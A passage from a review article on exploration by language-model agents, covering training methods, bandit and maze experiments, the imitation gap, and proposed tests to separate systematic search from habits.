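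EMPO² has the agent write a tip after each attempt, such as a reminder that it searched the kitchen and bathroom without finding the green wire. In some later attempts, the harness adds up to ten relevant tips to the prompt. For some of these attempts, training removes the tips from the prompt, so the model learns to act as if it had read them. The agent also gets a bonus of 1/n for reaching a state, where n is the number of similar states seen before.

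EMPO² improved on GRPO's result by a relative 128.6% in ScienceWorld and 11.3% in WebShop. The ScienceWorld gain looks especially large because GRPO did poorly there. Without further training, the trained agent also adapted to new tasks within a few attempts when it could keep its notes. The method combines tips, training without tips and a novelty bonus, and the overall gain doesn't show which was most important.

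A model can also search more widely during training without learning to explore in context. Szot and colleagues had a model write a high-level strategy before acting, and encouraged it to vary these strategies only during training. On their coding problems, the original model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 attempts. The success rate per attempt was 64% after ordinary training and 73% after their method, so their model must have learned to solve some problems that the original had failed in all 2,048 attempts. Paprika has no such mechanism and depends on the original model sometimes succeeding.

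### Lower regret and abandoned arms

Training can improve an agent's average performance without making it a more reliable explorer. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on bandits with five arms and 50 rounds, then tested them over 300 rounds. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach one version to write out UCB's calculations. They trained the others with reinforcement learning, basing rewards on the payouts, on the true quality of the chosen arm, or on whether the choice matched UCB's. The last column of the table shows how often an agent never chose the best arm again after round 50.

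| Player (7-billion-parameter model) | Average reward | Rounds on the best arm | Best arm abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.79 | 63% | 0% |
| Trained on UCB's calculations | 1.05 | 81% | 6.2% |
| Rewarded with payouts | 1.01 | 80% | 1.6% |
| Rewarded for the arm's true quality | 1.01 | 81% | 3.1% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 7.8% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 3.1% |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 72% | 25% |

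All the trained models earned more than the untrained one, but they all sometimes abandoned the best arm, which the untrained model never did. The model that chose the best arm in the most rounds also abandoned it more often than any other language model. After training, the agent tended to choose the best arm in either nearly every round of a run or almost none, much like GPT-4 with the basic prompt.

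These percentages come from only 64 runs, so 7.8% is five runs and UCB's 3.1% is two. If two players were equally likely to abandon the best arm, a split of five to none would still occur by chance about 6% of the time. The stronger evidence is in the written reasoning of the model rewarded for matching UCB. In 98% of cases, it used a formula like this one:

average reward + C × √(ln(n + 1) ÷ n)

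Here n is the number of times the agent has pulled that arm. In the real UCB rule, the bonus also depends on the total number of rounds, so it grows while an arm is not being pulled. With C = 0.5, the setting Chen and colleagues used, UCB's bonus for an arm pulled twice rises from 0.70 at round 50 to 0.84 at round 300. In the model's formula it stays at 0.37, so after two unlucky pulls an arm may never be tried again.

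Rewarding a model for matching UCB's choices usually doesn't expose this mistake. Late in a run, UCB mostly picks the arm with the best average, so a greedy model usually matches it and gets the reward. UCB returns to neglected arms too rarely for those rounds to affect training much.

The untrained model didn't necessarily explore better. It abandoned no arms because it kept spreading its choices around, which also lowers expected reward in every round. The result helps reconcile two findings about training. Before training, the small Gemma models that Schmied and colleagues used tried too few arms, and training made them try more. Qwen tried arms too evenly, and training made it greedier. In both cases, training probably pushed the model towards whatever earned the most in 50 rounds, which may not suit a longer task.

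The two ways of copying UCB also differed in how well they transferred to unfamiliar rewards. A model fine-tuned on UCB's calculations for rewards of 0 and 1 made systematic errors on negative rewards, which it had never seen in training. The model trained with reinforcement learning to match UCB's choices remained reliable on the same test.

### What each approach costs and where it works

Posterior sampling with a language model needs no training, but the user pays for model calls in every new environment. Each episode takes one call to draw a hypothesis, one for each action and one to update the belief. On the three-state river, 35 episodes of six moves need up to 35 × 8 = 280 calls. At the prices of the time, one run cost about $0.90 with GPT-4o and $7.50 with o1-mini. Classical posterior sampling does the same job on an ordinary computer for almost nothing, so the language-model version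 only makes sense where the belief is hard to put into numbers, as in customer service. The method is general in principle, but Arumugam and Griffiths had to write separate descriptions and sampling prompts for each environment.

Training a model to explore takes most of the time and computation up front. Each of Zhang and colleagues' training runs took between a few hours and about four days on a single data-centre processor. Their method also needs an optimal or near-optimal solution to every training problem, which can be hard to compute for complex problems. Paprika doesn't need solutions, but generating the attempts takes longer than updating the model. LaMer takes about twice as long to train as ordinary reinforcement learning because it has to make its attempts one after another. Once trained, these models can explore a new environment without the extra calls.

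Transformers trained from scratch are the most specialised of the three. They have no general knowledge from text, so they can't predict that a knife is likely to be in a kitchen drawer. Training an existing language model keeps that knowledge. Paprika and LaMer show that better exploration can also carry over to tasks outside the training set, though so far only to other short text games or new chores in the same kind of household. Neither study tested whether an agent trained this way would search an unfamiliar building more thoroughly or work out the rules of a game without instructions.

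## What do the failures show about how models generalise?

Training can improve exploration, but that doesn't tell us why models explored badly in the first place. There are at least five explanations, and each predicts something different about an unfamiliar environment:

- Models imitate text by people who already knew the answer. They should then skip steps whose only benefit is information, yet draw good conclusions from evidence that someone else has collected.
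- Models copy patterns in the context. Repetition should then breed more repetition whatever the rewards, and should weaken when the harness hides the record.
- Models apply rules of thumb tied to the format of a task and don't run a search procedure. Their results should then change when the same environment appears in a different wording, orientation or size.
- Models could explore but lose track of what they have seen. A complete and readable record should then cure most of the problem.
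- Models are weak in general. All the failures should then fade together as models improve.

Several of these can be true at once, and different models may fail for different reasons.

### Two doors and a sign

A treasure worth 10 points is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and an agent loses 1 point if it reads a sign that identifies the right door. An expert who knows the right door has no reason to read the sign, so it opens the door and earns 10. Recordings of a thousand such experts therefore show about half going left, half going right, and nobody reading the sign. An agent that imitates these moves perfectly opens a door at random and earns 5 on average, while one that reads the sign first earns 9.

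Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the difference between the expert's policy and the imitator's the imitation gap. They prove that a student trained to match an expert ends up, at best, with an average:

π_student(o) = E[π_expert(s) | the student observes o]

Here s is the full state, which the expert sees, and o is the part the student sees. In the paper's "lighthouse" example, the goal is at one end of a corridor and the student sees only the nearest squares. The average of "always left" and "always right" is a coin flip, so the student picks a direction at random again at every step, like the explorer in the 25-room corridor that kept drawing a new hypothesis.

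That would explain exploration at the level of a random walk. But a language model's input also includes its own earlier moves, and *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that this leads to a different mistake. In recordings of experts who know where the treasure is, a step to the left is evidence that the treasure is on the left. A model that continues such recordings will treat its own steps as the same kind of evidence, even though it had no information about the treasure's location when it took them.

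For example, suppose the experts step towards the treasure 90% of the time. After the model itself takes three steps to the left, its odds for the left are 9³ to 1, or 729 to 1. It then gets a hint, of a kind that is correct 85% of the time, that the treasure is on the right. It should now assign the right-hand door a probability of 0.85, but its odds still favour the left by about 129 to 1. To avoid this error, the model should learn from the effects of its own actions but not from the fact that it chose them. Ortega and colleagues show that choosing actions this way amounts to posterior sampling.

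Some results fit this account. In bandit tasks, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 rarely switched arms after an unrewarded choice, as if choosing an arm were evidence that it was good. Models also did better when they worked from a script's record of a building than when they explored it themselves, and extended reasoning improved their conclusions more than their choice of what to observe.

The tiger problem fits this explanation less well. GPT-4o opened a door after one growl, much as an informed expert would open one straight away. But it kept listening when the prompt repeatedly stated that the odds were even. A model that only imitated informed experts would have no examples of listening to follow, so GPT-4o must have learned elsewhere that people who don't know something should find out.

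### When imitation does teach exploration

The argument applies only if the expert uses information that the student can't see. According to *RAIL* (2026), the imitation gap disappears if the expert's choices depend only on what the student also observes. Otherwise, as *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out, the expert never demonstrates the exploration that the student needs.

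Experts who start out ignorant do demonstrate exploration. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained a network purely by imitation on a task with five variables, some of which influenced others. The expert first changed each variable in turn, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. In the training examples, variable D never influenced variable E. In the test, D was a major influence on E, and the network discovered this by experiment and earned close to the best possible reward. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked the five that mattered, the network also experimented correctly on combinations it had never seen in training.

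They also found that Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word, could apply experimental strategies to new cases when its prompt contained examples of experiments with explanations. This is good evidence that training by imitation does not in principle prevent a model from learning to experiment. It is weaker evidence about an agent exploring a maze without help, because the demonstrations or the cue had already established what to test.

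Ordinary text contains both kinds of demonstrator. A game walkthrough leaves out the dead ends, while a discussion between programmers hunting for a bug keeps them. If a share q of the demonstrators in the sign example are ignorant and read the sign, an imitator that can't tell the two groups apart earns 5 + 4q on average, or 6 when q is a quarter. If something in the prompt indicates that the demonstrator in this situation would be ignorant, the imitator can follow the ignorant group and earn 9. This may be why stating the odds helped GPT-4o, and perhaps also why some models explored far more when the Treasure Rooms prompt didn't mention rewards.

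Practice in the environment can also close the gap. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) shows that a student that practises while an expert corrects it, and that remembers its whole history, can eventually match the expert's average performance if the history reveals the hidden fact and the student can recover from early mistakes. In the sign example, the student can't recover if the first door ends the game. Students that learned only from recordings struggled.

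The other remedy is reward-based training, which recent reasoning models have had a lot of. Weihs and colleagues accept that it often helps after imitation, but their "poisoned doors" example shows a case where it doesn't. One door gives a reward of 1 for entering a long secret code, which never changes. The other doors need no code. One of them gives 2 and the rest give −2, and the good one changes each time. The expert knows which door is good, so it never enters the code. With four doors in total, the imitator opens the three without a code equally often and averages (2 − 2 − 2) ÷ 3, or about −0.67. To do better, it would have to abandon what it has learned and then enter the whole code by chance.

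The sign is a milder case. If a model never reads it, training has nothing to reinforce, but if the model reads it in one attempt out of a hundred, that attempt earns a reward of 9 and training can build on it. So it matters how often a model tries something unusual, and reward-based training can reduce this variety. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports that on Sokoban, FrozenLake and Sudoku, ordinary reinforcement learning slightly raised the success rate of an agent's most likely attempt, while the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeded kept falling.

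### Copying the record

Copying and imitating an expert can both lead an agent to repeat itself, but a model that imitates competent people should be less inclined to repeat a visible failure. Copying therefore better explains two results. Kwon and colleagues found that models copied the worst earlier program more than the best, and Schmied and colleagues' smallest model copied even random actions.

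Copying explains less about larger models, since the largest Gemma 2 model mostly avoided copying and still left many arms untried. Copying also may not cause every loop, because agents in Sandfuchs and colleagues' grids got stuck in loops even when they had almost no history to copy. But a longer history did make the looping worse, as the copying explanation predicts.

A simple experiment could separate the two explanations more cleanly by showing a model the same record of moves under one of two labels, either that an experienced player chose them or that they were chosen by coin flips. If the model imitates experts, it should follow the record when it is labelled as an experienced player's and largely ignore it when it is labelled as random. If the model copies patterns, the label should make little difference.

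### Larger grids

The easiest way to detect rules of thumb is to change something that a search procedure would ignore, such as the size of the map. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How language models extrapolate outside the training data*, trained Llama 3 8B on 50,000 text grids of up to 10 squares per side and tested it on 3,000 grids of up to 20 per side. Each grid has exactly one valid route, and the prompt lists every wall and pit, so the task is planning with nothing hidden.

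Kim and colleagues varied what the model learned to write before its answer. One version wrote only the moves. Another first wrote the route backwards from the goal, as a chain of thought. A third listed the possible moves from each square and where they led until it reached the goal, then traced the route back. They call this search tree a cognitive map. They also trained a model to carry out depth-first search by moving around the grid. The table shows the best variant of each.

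| What the model learned to produce | Correct route in one go | Reached the goal move by move |
|---|---|---|
| Moves only | 19.0% | 32.1% |
| The route as a chain of thought | 26.5% | 33.9% |
| A search tree | 76.5% | 88.5% |
| Depth-first search | – | 94.5% |

The first two versions fail more abruptly than these averages suggest. Each side of a test grid had a random length from 2 to 20, so about 22% of the test grids were no larger than the training grids. A model that solved all of those and no others would score about 22% in the middle column, close to the first two versions' scores. The model that wrote a search tree must have solved at least 70% of the larger grids.

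The same network, trained on the same mazes, carried its skill over to larger ones only when it had learned a procedure rather than just the results of one. This supports the rule-of-thumb explanation for models that learn from finished answers, and counts against the stronger claim that language models can't run a search at all. Depth-first search reached the goal most often but took far more moves, roughly the square of the length of the shortest route.

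Prompting didn't work as a substitute for training. Given up to four examples, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o and o1 all failed to produce useful search trees, although o1 solved up to 38% of the grids when it answered in its own way. All three models are from 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones.

Later experiments also found that how far a skill extends depends on the form of training. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) found that transformers trained on one task alone failed on longer versions of it, but could succeed when trained on related tasks at the same time. In *Revisiting the Necessity of Lengthy Chain-of-Thought in Vision-centric Reasoning Generalization* (2025), a model that reads images was trained on mazes with sides of 4 to 9 cells and then did well on mazes with sides of 10. The version trained with minimal reasoning, mainly locating positions in the image, did better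 than the one trained with elaborate visual reasoning. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't always help, though adding one row and column is a much easier test than doubling the sides.

### Partly hidden mazes in English and Icelandic

*MazeEval* varies both maze size and language, and its mazes are partly hidden. The model receives its own coordinates, the goal's coordinates, and the distance it can move in each direction before hitting a wall. Its prompt also lists every position it has visited and its observations there. A run ends in failure if the model visits one cell ten times or makes 3n² moves in an n × n maze.

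These mazes have no loops, so depth-first search would solve all of them at any size. It needs at most 2(n² − 1) moves and never enters a cell more than five times. Most of the models, all from 2024 and 2025, failed beyond about 9 × 9, and every failure came from visiting one cell too often. OpenAI's o3 solved every maze up to 15 × 15 and one 30 × 30 maze, but failed at 40 × 40. The other models evidently weren't searching systematically, or couldn't keep it up. They were given the list of visited cells, so missing information can't explain the failures.

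Some models found the same mazes harder in Icelandic. The largest size that Claude Sonnet 4 solved at least once dropped from 12 in English to 8 in Icelandic, and for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro it dropped from 11 to 8. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 8 in both languages, and o3 showed no difference. With five mazes per size, only the pooled difference is statistically reliable. It suggests that the models rely partly on English text to navigate, but they may just understand Icelandic instructions less reliably. Asking them in Icelandic which directions are open would help to distinguish these explanations.

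### Other formats and rotated maps

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave models fully visible mazes in two text formats. One lists which cells connect, and the other draws the maze in rows of characters. With instructions to reason step by step, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 86% of the 5 × 5 mazes from the list and 34% from the drawing. A search procedure needs the connections, and a model that has to extract them from a drawing can make mistakes before the search begins. The drop therefore shows dependence on the format, but it doesn't show which step failed. (The sample drawing in the paper also has an exit that is walled off from the rest of the maze. If that is more than a careless illustration, some of the drop may come from faulty mazes.)

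Arghal and colleagues rotated, mirrored and transposed fully visible grids, and swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference to GPT-OSS-20B's performance. This doesn't rule out a directional habit like the one Sandfuchs and colleagues saw in other models, which tended to move up and right, because the statistical test only checked whether the changed grids were harder on average. If the starts and goals lie in random directions, a model that is better at moving up than down will do better on some rotated grids and worse on others, and the average will hardly change. A better test would compare how much the result on each grid changes with how much it varies between repeated runs on the same grid.

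Arghal and colleagues had planned the same changes for their fog mazes, where a directional habit would matter more. They dropped the plan because the models did too badly in these mazes for the comparison to be useful. They suspect that the models had no training on similar problems and that practice in mathematics and coding doesn't carry over to mazes.

Objects with a familiar meaning affected GPT-OSS-20B's behaviour. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a key that opened nothing, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time. An agent choosing between the routes at random would do so about half the time. The key would not affect a search procedure, but Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games.

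Staying near the best result so far is another rule of thumb, and it doesn't seem to depend on having too few tries. In *Failing to Explore*, simple scripted strategies beat the models at every number of tries the researchers tested.

### Lost records and general weakness

The best evidence that models lose track of what they have seen comes from ARC-AGI-3, where a harness with better memory removed nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's shortfall. Forgetting explains much less of the failure of weaker models, which often did worse than random moves on Sandfuchs and colleagues' grids even though software redrew the map for them at every step. A better harness gives a model a record of its exploration, but the model still has to be able to use that record.

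The simplest evidence supports the explanation that models fail because they are generally weak. In Grams and colleagues' rooms, models with higher exam scores also tended to explore better, and the best ARC-AGI-3 scores rose steeply within eight months. But the failures haven't all diminished together. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did well on ARC-AGI-2 and badly on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Opus 5.5 led in the photographed rooms but still tended to stop searching too early.

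This explanation predicts when the failures will end but, unlike the others, doesn't describe what goes wrong in the meantime, so it could be true alongside any of them.

### What a score can't establish

A failure in one set-up is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved almost none of Li and colleagues' smallest mazes when it was given the list of connections and had to answer directly. It solved 78% when the prompt told it to reason first. GPT-4o's coverage of the Treasure Rooms depended heavily on whether the prompt mentioned rewards. To conclude that a model can't explore, researchers would have to try a range of prompts and harnesses, including ones that suit the model.

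Inferring a general skill from success on one family of games requires just as much care. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that most agents trained by reinforcement learning are tested on tasks and interfaces much like those used in training. Paprika and LaMer are only partial exceptions.

A high score also doesn't show how a model solved the task. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* describes small GPT-2 models that learned to move around grids. A model trained on random walks developed a map-like representation of the space, while training on shortest paths led to a fundamentally different algorithm. The researchers had to examine and intervene in the models' internal workings to discover this.

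Similarly, we can't tell from the success rate alone whether o3 searches well or guesses well in *MazeEval*. In the mazes that o3 solved, the shortest route was 89% to 100% as long as the one it took. This is better than one would expect from depth-first search, because an explorer without a map has to guess at some forks. The mazes may have few long dead ends, or the distances to the walls and the position of the goal may give good clues about which branch to take.

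### Practice on similar tasks

Contamination means that the training data contained the test or something close to it. It competes with the five explanations above because it can account for successes as well as uneven results. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues complained early on, in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, that many claims about new cognitive abilities in language models overlooked contamination. Contamination may also have helped OpenAI's models on Sandfuchs and colleagues' grids.

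A model may have memorised answers during training, such as the recipes for Little Alchemy 2. New or secret test items rule that out. They don't rule out practice on many tasks of the same type, which would prepare the model for new items too. *MazeEval* calls itself "unpolluted" on the grounds that nobody had published a dataset in its exact format. This makes memorised answers unlikely, but maze problems in other formats are common, and the argument doesn't cover models trained after the benchmark appeared in July 2025.

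An agent that has learned to search by practising on mazes really can search mazes. But high scores after heavy practice are weak evidence of how well it would search environments it didn't practise on.

### Changes that would separate search from habit

Each of the following changes leaves the difficulty of the search the same or alters it by a known amount.

| Change | If the model runs a search procedure | If it follows a habit | Closest existing test |
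|---|---|---|---|
| Replace familiar names with invented ones | It covers as much as before, unless the names gave useful hints | It does much worse, or treats all options alike | Misleading labels on bandits |
| Rotate or mirror a foggy map | Its route turns with the map | It still drifts the same way and gets stuck in different places | Rotations of fully visible grids |
| Enlarge the map and the step limit | Moves grow at the rate expected of the procedure | Coverage collapses beyond a familiar size | Kim and colleagues' grids, *MazeEval* |
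| Reverse the controls, or change one rule partway through | It notices the surprise, tests the change and recovers | It keeps making the old moves | Secretly moved objects in three rooms |

Some models do worse when the options are renamed. Qwen3-32B, for example, did as well as UCB on a bandit until the arms had misleading names. In Little Alchemy 2, swapping some recipes while keeping the familiar names would show whether a model adjusts when the game's results contradict the recipes it has memorised.

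Altering the rules is the most demanding change, because a model trained on thousands of ordinary mazes has also been trained on rotated and enlarged ones, but probably on few in which "left" starts to mean "right" after thirty moves. A scripted explorer with fixed controls would fail too, so the fair comparison is with a program that checks its predictions and repeats its tests when a prediction is wrong.

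Any of these results would be easier to interpret if researchers first checked that the model can read the changed version, for instance by asking it which neighbouring cells are open, because a reading error looks just like a failed search. It would also help to record the order in which the agent visits places. Two agents can both cover 80% of a map even if only one of them returned to the nearest unexplored branch after each dead end.
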